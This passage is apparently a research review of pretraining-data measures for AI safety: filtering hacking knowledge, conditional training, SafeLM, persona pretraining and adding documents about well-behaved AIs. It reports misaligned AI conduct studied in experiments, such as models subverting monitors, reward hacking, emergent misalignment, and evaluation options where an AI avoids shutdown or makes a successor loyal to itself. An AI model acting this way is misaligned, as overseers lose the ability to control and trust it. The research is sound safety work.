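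Deleting documents also would not stop a model from gaining hacking skill through practice. In reinforcement learning, a model writes programs, runs them and finds out why they fail, thousands of times. It would learn a lot about how software breaks even if none of the tasks mentioned security.

A reader replying to another of O'Brien's posts argued that it is easier for language models to find and fix a flaw than to build a working attack, which takes several steps in the right order with little feedback. If this is right, a developer could still remove text and tasks about building attacks and keep those about finding and fixing flaws. This difference may not last, since the agents in AISI's test completed long attacks of this kind.

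Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works best when it removes an entire field of science or engineering. It has worked badly for simple tendencies, as in EleutherAI's tests, and for niche subjects within a science. They leave open whether it can limit an ability that is closely intertwined with a useful one, as hacking is with computer defence. O'Brien, a co-author, had also expected biology to be hard to separate, and was surprised by how well the separation worked.

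Removing hacking skill would help against misalignment as well as misuse. Many of the proposed methods for containing an uncooperative model are computer-security measures, so O'Brien thinks a model that knows less about hacking would be easier to control. Wei also said that the tradeoffs could be different for misalignment. A commenter on his post suggested that this may be because a criminal can give a model tools and time to look things up, while a model trying to sabotage its developer or evade a monitor would depend more on what it can do unaided. Filtering might therefore be more useful against a misbehaving model than against a determined user, but this is still a guess.

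### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Indian Express reported on 24 October 2026 that Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement-learning environments for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model, while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

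With the measures, K3.1 Pro failed 19% of the tasks instead of 9.5%, so it kept most of its skill. The effect was modest compared with that of the *Deep Ignorance* filter, though the tests are too different for an exact comparison.

Moonshot started filtering after pretraining had finished, which may explain some of the difference. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related text from its midtraining data and vulnerability research from its reinforcement-learning tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that filtering loses most of its effect if it starts even partway through pretraining.

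The late start also made the measure affordable to test, because Moonshot didn't need a second pretraining run. A small safety team could ask for the same comparison. Most of the work would be finding the hacking tasks among the reinforcement-learning environments, which the team could do by having a model read the task descriptions.

The availability of other developers' models limits what Moonshot's measures achieved. On the same internal test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open model, scored 85.7%, as IT之家 reported. K3.1 Pro trails it by almost five points but would have led by almost five without the measures. Moonshot therefore avoided releasing the open model with the highest score on this test, but an attacker could use DeepSeek's model instead. On two other exploit tests, K3.1 Pro scored well below the leading American models and above GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight rival. Moonshot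 gave no scores on those tests for the version without the measures, so it is unclear how much of the gap with the American models the measures caused.

Users can also retrain the model. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the weights have been public since 4 November and that the licence lets users modify and fine-tune them. The weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, so an attacker would need about 70 H100 chips just to hold them in memory. This rules out hobbyists but not anyone who can rent a cluster. Moonshot's two scores do not measure how quickly an attacker could restore the missing skill. Much of it might come back easily, given what the model kept from K3's pretraining.

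The independent tests published so far appear to cover only K3. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had K3 attack a simulated corporate network. On average it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack, while the strongest American models reached 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Users who dislike K3.1 Pro's restrictions can still download K3, the weaker model.

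O'Brien thinks one could plausibly accuse Moonshot of using filtering to look safe, since headlines said the company had curbed hacking although the measured effect was weak. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter review written before the weights were public, notes that the announcement was a launch post, not a technical report, but praises it as a frank account of a deliberate reduction. They can both be right, because Moonshot published a comparison with and without its measures, which few developers have done, and the comparison shows that the measures did little.

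### OpenAI's and Reflection's open-weight models

OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it published in 2025, and then studied how dangerous they could become in the worst case if someone deliberately retrained them. According to Casper and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found that the filtering was ineffective. Casper and colleagues take this, together with the good results of *Deep Ignorance*, to suggest that the success of filtering depends heavily on how a developer does it. They could not compare the cases precisely because developers often don't publish how much data they filtered or how much computing power they spent on filtering. One possible explanation for the difference is that OpenAI deleted far less data. Another is that a larger, more capable model recovers more from what remains, which would be worse for a small team.

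A mistake of this kind is permanent. OpenAI could withdraw an update that made its chatbot too flattering, but it cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

Reflection apparently did not filter weapons or hacking knowledge out of Beam's pretraining data, although its report's opening summary of safety work says that pretraining "filtered harmful content", along with personal information. The report's detailed account lists duplicate text, personal data and sexual content, and adds that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms.

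The biology tests are consistent with this. Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open models, and Beam came eighth on two tests of general biology but tied for third on a virology test. It came first, with 61%, on a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, where a score of 31% beats the median expert. The top five models scored within a point of one another on the pathogen test, so Beam's first place means little, but its dangerous knowledge clearly doesn't lag behind its general knowledge. Reflection's main safeguard is training the model to refuse. Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, more than all but one of the other models, but users can train those refusals away.

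Beam's pretraining team found that the standard quality filters would have deleted between 80% and 88% of the scientific, mathematical and programming web text that ended up in the training mix, about 1.8 trillion tokens, so it built separate filters to keep this material. A safety team that wanted some of the biology deleted would be asking the same people to undo part of that work.

Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control, meaning it makes no material difference compared with similar open-weight models. A developer that uses this standard has little reason to filter if its competitors do not. Moonshot's promise not to extend the absolute frontier is also easy to keep while closed models remain far ahead. The ten employees would need another argument for filtering, and they could point to regulation. The Indian Express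 reports that shortly before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find software flaws. If those rules take effect, a Chinese company may want a filter for legal reasons as well as for safety.

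## Labelling or rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

Filtering has worked better on facts than on habits. One proposed explanation is that a model has to see bad behaviour before it can recognise and avoid it, which would fit EleutherAI's poor results with a model trained without toxic text. Several research groups have therefore labelled harmful text in the training data, rewritten it or inserted comments into it instead of deleting it.

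Labelling and rewriting do not replace a weapons filter, because a model can still learn a laboratory protocol that carries a label, and a passage rewritten with its facts intact still contains the dangerous ones. Most of the experiments measure offensive language or compliance with harmful requests, so they mainly concern misuse. Only the latest, from August 2026, also tested what a model does when it has to make its own decision, which bears on misalignment.

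### Toxic text that made a model easier to correct

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small early relative of Olmo 3, on mixtures of clean and toxic text. The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, training each version twice.

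They expected toxic text to help because of how models store concepts. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal numbers, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here v(i) and v(j) are the two directions, each of length one. The value is 0 if the concept overlaps with nothing and 1 if it shares its direction with another. In a toy model with twelve concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in training had unusually high entanglement. Its entanglement fell towards the average as its share of the data grew. If the same holds for toxicity in a model trained on clean text, pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it away from harmless concepts.

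To use this, they applied inference-time intervention, also called steering, which finds the direction for toxicity in 30 parts of the network and shifts the model's internal numbers away from it while the model writes. They also tried preference tuning. The table pairs versions that had similar error on ordinary text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts are public sets of prompts that tend to draw out abuse.

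| Pretraining text | Later treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Error on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
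| Clean | Preference tuning | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic | Preference tuning | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Training on toxic text made the model worse before treatment but better after it. The gain is clearest on ToxiGen. On the other set of prompts, it disappears when the clean model gets strong steering and the toxic one gets medium steering, which add about the same error. The preference tuning result is more useful for a small team, because many developers already do preference tuning, whereas steering adds a step to running the model. Supervised fine-tuning gained only about two points from the toxic text.

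Steering worked best when toxic text made up 10% of the training data. Above that, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own figure by experiment, since theirs comes from a model with a billion parameters and at most 26 billion tokens of text. When they attacked the models with optimised strings of characters, strong steering cut the success rate to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the one trained with toxic text. The test used 200 prompts, so the gap is 15 prompts and could be chance.

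Each run took less than 12 hours on 16 H100 chips, so all twelve would cost at most about $4,600 at $2 an hour per chip. A safety team could easily repeat the experiment on its company's own text. If that text already contains some abuse, the team could ask the company to filter out less of the abuse instead of adding any.

### Conditional training

Labelling is an older idea. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared several ways of using judgements about text during pretraining, and the best overall was conditional training. It works as follows:

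1. A program splits each document into short segments, which are sentences for prose and lines for code.
2. A scorer rates each segment. For offensive language, this was a small published classifier of toxic comments.
3. The program puts a "good" marker before each segment that scores above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest.
4. The model trains on everything, markers included, with the usual next-token objective.
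5. In use, the developer starts each piece of text with the "good" marker.

Conditional training teaches a model how likely a text is given its marker, whereas ordinary pretraining teaches it only how likely the text is. The model still learns from the bad segments, but it associates them with a marker that the developer never uses in prompts.

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. The average toxicity score of the models' output fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with markers. The researchers ran the same comparison for leaked personal information and for Python code that broke a style guide. Filtering reduced unwanted text nearly as much as markers did, and slightly more for the code, but on the personal information and code tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method.

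Introducing the markers later in training gave worse results. The score for personal information was 0.0013 when markers ran throughout training, 0.0018 when they started halfway and 0.0023 when they covered only about the last tenth. The gap was larger under attack. An automated adversary needed ten rounds of improving its prompts to extract as much personal information from the model with markers throughout as it extracted after one round from a model with late markers. But the scores kept rising with each round, so a persistent attacker still makes progress.

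The results come from very small models. Korbak and colleagues mention that later work on Google's PaLM 2 got good results for toxicity by marking only a fraction of the pretraining text. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, a simpler scheme that began each post with a sentence labelling it toxic or non-toxic cut the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 19.0, but the other score only from 31.2 to 30.1.

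Conditional training also lets whoever runs the model choose between "good" and "bad" output by supplying the matching marker. A company that runs the model on its own servers can always supply the "good" marker, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can supply the "bad" one. Deletion does not have this weakness against misuse.

### SafeLM: rewriting, refusals and tags

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined most of these ideas in SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model built mainly at Carnegie Mellon University. They scored each web page from 0 (safe) to 5 (severely harmful), using the higher of the ratings from a 7-billion-parameter language model and a small classifier. They then used the score to decide how to treat the page.

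Pages scoring 0 stayed unchanged. For scores 1 to 3, an 8-billion-parameter model rewrote the page to add context and warnings, using one of twelve styles ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures. A page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains such a picture to a child. The published extract of the new version does not mention the city or the year, which is a reason to check how much information the rewriting removes. Pages scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. The same model then turned those dialogues into articles, which Maini and colleagues call moral education.

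Finally, they inserted a warning tag at a random 5% of positions in the unsafe text. When the trained model writes, a procedure called Safe Beam Search keeps several candidate continuations, estimates how likely the tag is to come next in each, and discards the half with the highest estimates.

Nearly every version refused harmful requests after ordinary safety fine-tuning. Differences appeared when the researchers trained the models a little further on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after that training.

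| Pretraining text | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Web text unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added | about 8% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model less safe than training without a filter. This is the most direct evidence against deletion, though it comes from one small model. Each later row of the table includes everything in the rows above it, so the contribution of a part might change if the researchers added the parts in another order. Maini and colleagues write that moral education brings the largest gain, but its 5.1-point improvement is the smallest in the table. Warning tags worked far better in pretraining than in fine-tuning alone, where attack success was about 30%.

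Maini and colleagues found that SafeLM did no worse on standard ability tests and refused no more often in a sample of 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Another group, whose method is described below, found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of the harmless prompts in the group's tests, about twice the rate of the group's own models. When the group replaced SafeLM's post-training with its own, refusals of harmless prompts fell to 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. Part of SafeLM's safety may therefore come from refusing too much.

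The method behind the 8% figure would also be hard for a company to accept. It searches with ten candidates at once, so every answer takes at least ten times the computation of ordinary text generation. The 20% result needs no extra computation once training is over.

### When in pretraining to begin

A small team may get permission for a measure only after a training run has started, so it matters whether the measure can begin late. Most of the same group tested this with the SafeLM measures in a later paper, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, with safe text only at first. They introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and tags at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never.

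With ordinary generation, the models that got the measures after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest when pretraining ended, and the model that saw only safe text was the least safe. After the extra mathematics training, starting at about 20% was best. With Safe Beam Search, starting from the first token was best in most tests, presumably because the model had longer to connect the tag with harmful text. The exception was attacks with optimised strings of characters, where the search worked better in models that had started at 20% or 60%. Without the search, the starting point made no noticeable difference against these attacks.

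A late start also reduces the total amount of safety text a model sees, so the experiment changes two things at once. Sam and colleagues answer that more safety text did not consistently make models safer, which suggests that timing has its own effect but doesn't show how large it is. Measuring that effect would require several training runs for each start time, with the same amount of safety text in every run.

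On a trivia test, the model trained with the measures from the start answered 12.7% of questions correctly, compared with 10.0% when the measures started 20% of the way through training, 5.8% when they started at 60%, and 6.0% for the safe-only model. Scores on other tests of ordinary ability barely changed. If the trivia result holds, deleting every page that a safety classifier flags makes a model lose many ordinary facts, and rewriting the pages preserves some of them.

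The best time to start is different for measures that remove knowledge. Rathi and Radford's token filter had to start early in training. In *DETER*, the filter ran throughout and only the active suppression started late. Starting suppression later made the medical knowledge harder to restore, but this advantage shrank as models grew. At 521 million parameters, suppression from the start of training kept about 85% of the resistance to restoration gained by starting 60% of the way through, and it did less damage to general knowledge and biology. A team could therefore add suppression late, but it would need to start the filter early.

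### Synthetic Persona Pretraining

All the measures so far teach a model what is bad or how to refuse. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) try to give the model a persona, a character with definite values, while it is still learning to predict text. The values come from a written list called the constitution. The theory is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of speaker, and post-training picks out a mixture of them to be the assistant. If so, a well-designed speaker in the pretraining text might be a better starting point than those found in web text.

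The method has three stages. First, the researchers scored the collection with SafeLM's classifier and selected every document with a score of 3 or more, plus an equal quantity of harmless ones, about a tenth of all documents. A language model read the constitution and the first part of each selected document, then wrote a short first-person comment about the document, citing articles of the constitution where they applied. The comment was inserted where the model had stopped reading, after a marker for the assistant. Second, the researchers trained a model on the documents and comments together. Third, they fine-tuned it on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant answers in the same character and voice.

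The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. At each size, they compared an ordinary model, a model that learned nothing from the harmful documents, and models trained with the comments from the first token, only in midtraining, or at both stages.

In every version, the comments helped the model resist attempts to talk it into harmful answers, and adding them only in midtraining worked as well as adding them from the start. On tests of values, however, only the models with comments from the first token clearly improved. These tests included questions about what the constitution requires and dilemmas that the training never covered. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must choose whether to report or hide them. At the larger size, the early version chose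 the risky option 19 points less often than the midtraining version and 18 points less often than the ordinary model. At the smaller size, the gaps were about 4 and 2 points.

A small safety team that could test only the 1.7-billion-parameter model would have concluded that the comments have almost no effect on the dilemma results. The larger model also trained on five times as much text, so the experiment can't show whether the model's size or the extra text caused the difference between the two models.

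The gains on dilemmas also depended on the last stage, and most of them disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary answers to the same prompts. In another test, they removed every conversation that cited a given article of the constitution. The early model still cited that article, on average 21% as often as with the full set, while the ordinary model never did. Some of what the model learned from the comments had evidently carried over to the assistant.

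Training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened refusals, raising the success rate of plain harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. The chemistry training also weakened the models' values, but the early versions kept their lead.

Minder and colleagues measured values by comparing the probabilities the model gave to fixed answers, because models this small often hedge when they write freely. A preference between two listed options is much weaker evidence than conduct in a real task. They did not test reinforcement learning, which can use as much computing power as pretraining in commercial models. They also wrote both the constitution and the questions that test it, though the dilemmas came from another group. The result is the best evidence so far that early documents can shift what a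 model prefers, but it is only weak evidence of whether a capable agent would behave better.

### What each method requires

The methods differ more in whose permission they need than in what they cost.

| Method | Generated text | Work for the safety team | Change to the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping some toxic text | None | Find the best share and check that post-training makes use of it | A looser filter, or one extra source |
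| Conditional training | None, only markers | Choose a scorer and a threshold | Markers throughout the text, and a "good" marker on every request afterwards |
| SafeLM | About 100 billion tokens for a 600-billion-token run | Write and test the instructions for rewriting, and read samples | Replacement of every flagged page, with optional tags |
| Persona comments from the first token | About 2.7 billion tokens for a 500-billion-token run | Write a constitution, choose a generator, check the comments and rewrite the fine-tuning answers | Insertions in a tenth of documents, plus a new marker |
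| Persona comments in midtraining | The same | The same | None before midtraining |

Scoring takes little compute. Running a classifier over the whole collection would take about 0.04% of the operations needed to train a 100-billion-parameter model, if the classifier had 124 million parameters like the one Korbak and colleagues used. Minder and colleagues needed 579 chip-hours to score a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens, although their program scored repeated documents only once.

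Writing text takes more computing power than labelling it. Using an 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite the same share of a 15-trillion-token collection as SafeLM's developers did would take about 0.9% of the operations of the training run, including reading the old pages and writing the new ones. That is three times what a team with 0.3% of the company's computing power could use, if the run took all of the company's chips. Writing the persona comments would take less than 0.1%, provided the generator didn't have to process the constitution again for each document.

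A poor classifier does less harm when it is used to label or comment on text than when it is used to delete it. When Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 check the SafeLM classifier, Claude agreed with only about 3% of the ratings of 5. Filtering with that classifier would discard a lot of harmless text, whereas a persona model would only be trained on some unnecessary comments.

Rewritten pages are the easiest of these changes to hand over because they are ordinary files that can replace the originals without new code. The pretraining team would still have to accept that a model wrote a sixth of the training text. Markers and inserted comments need a new special token, which the company has to decide on before training starts. Conditional training also imposes a rule on everyone who builds a product on the model.

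Of the two persona methods, a team of ten could plausibly get only the midtraining version approved. That version produced the gains against misuse but not those on the dilemmas. The early version would require the pretraining team to insert comments in a tenth of its documents and the post-training team to rewrite its answers in a matching voice. Few companies would agree to both changes based on results from a 3-billion-parameter model.

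## Changing what the training text says about AI

Minder and colleagues wrote a well-behaved character into the pretraining text because a model might otherwise base its assistant character on whatever speakers the web contains. A related worry is that a model that learns it is an AI might come to act like the AIs described on the web, where many stories and arguments feature AIs that lie to people, resist being switched off or seize power. A developer could remove such text, or outweigh it with documents in which AIs behave well. Both measures target misalignment, and neither would stop a user from getting help with a weapon.

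### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that models behave badly partly because their training text describes AIs behaving badly. TurnTrout (2025) set out this worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, an essay that much of the later work cites. TurnTrout is the online name of Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

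The argument for changing what the training text says about AI starts from the theory behind Minder and colleagues' method, which is that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of speaker, including science fiction computers. A model can also pick up a general claim from one document, such as that AIs lie to avoid being switched off, and act on it in a quite different setting.

Post-training then narrows this range of characters to a helpful assistant. The developer's examples cover only some situations, and in others the model may fall back on what it learned about similar characters. Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow harmful fine-tuning can cause, is some evidence for this. When researchers fine-tuned well-behaved models to write insecure code without warning the user, the models also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AIs should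 enslave humans. This training seems to have brought out a generally bad character. Anthropic has proposed a similar account of training, called the persona selection model.

The training text also contains many bad AI characters, as the hypothesis requires. Films and novels include hostile computers, and AI safety research describes AI deception in more detail than novels do. Post-training usually teaches the model that it is an AI, which could link the assistant to these descriptions.

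All of this is plausible, but a developer can't tell from it how strong the effect is or whether it lasts. Turner himself calls self-fulfilling misalignment still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. One reader of his essay suggested fine-tuning a small model on gloomy writing about AI to see whether the model became worse. Turner replied that similar evidence already existed, and that he was more interested in whether the effect stays strong when such text is scattered through the pretraining data.

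### Removing what a model could use against its developers

Text about AI might also make a model more dangerous by teaching it about its own situation. In May 2023, the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed removing alignment and machine-learning research from the training data for this reason. To deceive its developers successfully, a model would need to know that it is an AI in training, how training works, how testing differs from real use, what its overseers reward, and how they can examine its internal workings. It could learn most of this from the internet but could hardly deduce it from unrelated text.

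The crude version of his proposal drops the main online forums for alignment research and the machine-learning section of a large public archive of papers. He guessed that this would remove about 80% of the relevant material, because so much of it is in those few places. Some authors already add a string of characters to their posts to ask developers to leave the posts out of training data, but this works only if authors know about the practice and developers respect it.

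Millidge expected the loss of general ability to be small, since these sources are a tiny part of trillions of tokens of training data. He was surer of this for the forums than for the papers, which might improve a model's reasoning in general, as code seems to. If the loss were large, he would accept it, or perhaps have a model write plausible but subtly wrong documents on the same subjects. EleutherAI later tried false documents about biology, without convincing benefit. For developers that want models to help with safety research, he suggested training without the research, testing the model, and fine-tuning it on the research only after concluding that it was safe. Even then, he would leave out the exact procedures for testing models.

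A company that spends little on safety would almost certainly refuse to filter out all text about machine learning and AI, because its own engineers and many of its customers use its models for machine-learning work. In September 2025, Alek Westover of Redwood Research proposed a narrower filter that removes information about safety measures and strategies for subverting them. This would keep the rest of the machine-learning text and most of what people write about AI.

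Westover then tested the idea with O'Brien, Spencer Kitts and Cameron Tice. They pretrained models from scratch with and without text about ways of subverting safety measures and about the defences against subversion. The filtered models knew significantly less about these subjects but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. This result removes the main commercial objection to Millidge's version, at least for models of the size they trained. Similarly, the filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed specialised biology knowledge and left most other abilities intact.

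The experiment measured knowledge and did not test whether a filtered model would be easier to control. A capable model might look up the missing information or work it out. If it searched for ways around its own monitor, the search would be easy to spot in the logs, but a careless company may not read them.

The filter would also need regular updating, because safety researchers add to the text it has to catch each time they publish an account of what went wrong. O'Brien points out that, without filtering, future models will train on the public discussion of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, including detailed post-mortems. He is unsure how much this would help a misaligned model.

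Papers on safety measures often contain a few sensitive passages among ordinary machine learning, so the token filter in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* might work better on them than a filter that deletes whole papers.

### What a model loses without the context

Broader filters, which remove discussion of AI misbehaviour in general, might make a model worse in ways that a simple test would miss. One commenter on Geodesic's research gave the example of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. A model that had read nothing about reward hacking would probably do it less often at first. But reinforcement learning involves so many attempts that the model will eventually exploit a flaw and score well.

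What the model learns from that success may depend on what it has read. If its training text explains that reward hacking is a common result of badly designed tasks, the episode need not imply much about the model's character. The commenter argued that without that context, training on the same episode is more likely to make the model misaligned, and the model is less likely to correct itself. The commenter cited experiments in which models became broadly misaligned because an action meant something different to the model than to the people who set up the training. Removing the bad examples would also remove most of the writing that explains which AI actions people consider harmful and why.

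Nobody can say how large this effect is until someone runs reinforcement learning on matched models trained with and without the text. The loss of usefulness is easier to predict. A Geodesic researcher replied that a model trained without discussion of misalignment would understand AI much less well, so it would be worse at helping with alignment research and at advising policymakers and the public on the risks of very advanced AI. Geodesic therefore did not expect to recommend removing that discussion.

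Both objections apply less to Westover's narrower filter. A model can know that deceiving its developers is wrong, and why people worry about it, without knowing the details of the tools developers use to detect deception.

### Geodesic's experiment with good and bad examples

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports the kind of experiment that Turner had asked for. The researchers compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on 50 billion more. The versions differed only in what the text said about AI.

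The baseline was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, with a new midtraining stage. For the second version, the researchers used word lists to delete general discussion of AI, as well as text that mentioned intelligent non-human characters in a negative tone, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. The lists flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating documents from the rest. The other two versions kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the tokens in each stage. These documents showed AIs behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

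To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals that the developers specified or make it loyal to the AI's own values while it appears to follow the specification. The misaligned action would always help an AI with almost any goal, for instance by letting it avoid shutdown or gain resources. The researchers asked each question in eight formats, varying the wording and the order of the answers.

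The researchers wrote synthetic documents to match the 2,671 of these questions that were drawn from articles. For each question, six language models produced an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents included news articles, lecture transcripts, research papers and science fiction, and each explained why the AI had not chosen the alternative. There were nearly 15 million documents in total, averaging roughly 740 tokens each, or about 11 billion tokens altogether. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which were drawn from textbooks, so they could check whether the effect carried over to situations the documents did not cover.

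The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The paper's often-quoted fall from 45% to 9% therefore comes from models that had not yet become assistants, answering questions that matched the documents. The textbook questions are a better test, and the good documents worked about as well on them. But Claude wrote both sets of questions in the same style, so the documents' effect carried over to new situations in a familiar kind of quiz, which is easier than carrying over to real work.

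The baseline's 45% is close to the 50% that random guessing would give, so the baseline model had little preference between the two actions. The bad documents moved the model only six points on the questions they matched and not at all on the others, which is weak support for the idea that gloomy writing about AI makes models choose badly. The drop after filtering is better evidence that ordinary discussion of AI has some influence, since the model trained on little of it chose the aligned action noticeably more often. The experiment's clearest result is that many good examples can give a model a strong preference for the aligned answer.

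Adding 1% of good documents also did far more than deleting 9% of the text, and doing both worked about as well as adding the documents alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that adding documents worked better because the good documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it. The filtered model had seen hardly any examples of an AI facing such a choice. Their result fits the experiments in which labelling or rewriting harmful text improved a model's conduct more than deleting it did. Tice and colleagues would still consider removing some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, because a model might use them to infer when someone is watching.

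They also gave the models a personality questionnaire that covers traits such as narcissism and manipulativeness. According to one of the researchers, the good documents did better than filtering on this questionnaire too, although they were not about those traits.

### What post-training left of the difference

The researchers then put all four versions through the same post-training, modelled on Olmo 3's. Supervised fine-tuning used 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety. Preference tuning used 270,000 pairs of answers, 26,000 of them about safety. They did not use reinforcement learning.

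After post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the baseline chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, and the version trained with good documents did so on 9%. The second version's rate was also 9% before post-training, but the effect of the documents is the difference from the baseline, which was 25 percentage points after post-training and 36 before it.

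Post-training made the version with good documents slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to the choice of safety examples. These examples taught the models to refuse dangerous requests and avoid toxic language, which protects against misuse, but they hardly covered deception or power-seeking by the model itself. A company could easily write post-training examples about those subjects, but the experiment cannot show whether the documents would still add any benefit if it did.

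The version trained on documents about badly behaved AIs ended up better than the baseline, though worse than the version trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. Li and colleagues similarly found that training on text from 4chan made toxicity easier to remove later. Leaving a lot of discussion of misaligned AI in pretraining text may therefore do less harm than the base-model results suggest. But documents about badly behaved AIs were more harmful when added late, and their effect lasted through post-training.

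Fine-tuning a model on harmless material often weakens safeguards added in post-training, as in the SafeLM experiment with school mathematics. But when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on such material, the effect of the good documents persisted. They relate this to earlier research in which models given further training tended to revert to habits from pretraining. That tendency helps the developer if the pretraining habits are good.

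### Adding the documents late, and what they cost

Mixing the documents into all of pretraining takes a lot of compute. One per cent of a 15-trillion-token run is 150 billion tokens, and training on them would take 1% of the run's compute, not counting what it takes to write them. A team with 0.3% of the company's compute could not do that. Nobody knows whether a larger model needs the same share or whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, which Tice and colleagues list as an open question.

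They therefore tried adding the documents later. One version received 500 million tokens of them during midtraining only. Another finished midtraining without them, then trained on 500 million tokens of documents mixed with 500 million tokens replayed from midtraining. Before post-training, the later the documents came, the more they changed the model's choices. After post-training, the version with documents throughout did best, choosing the misaligned action 13.2% of the time. The version that got them at the very end chose it 15.2% of the time, after training on about a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

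This is the paper's most useful finding for the ten-person team. A billion tokens is less than 0.01% of a 15-trillion-token run, and the team can start from a copy of the finished base model, so the company loses nothing if the training fails. Training on 340 million tokens was also enough in OpenAI's later test of alignment midtraining, which included documents from this experiment and more extensive post-training.

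The documents reduced ordinary ability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after post-training. MMLU tests general knowledge, ARC-Easy tests school science, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

| Version | Average of seven tests | MMLU | ARC-Easy | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 49 | 53 | 85 | 66 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 48 | 53 | 83 | 65 |
| Good documents throughout | 45 | 51 | 74 | 55 |
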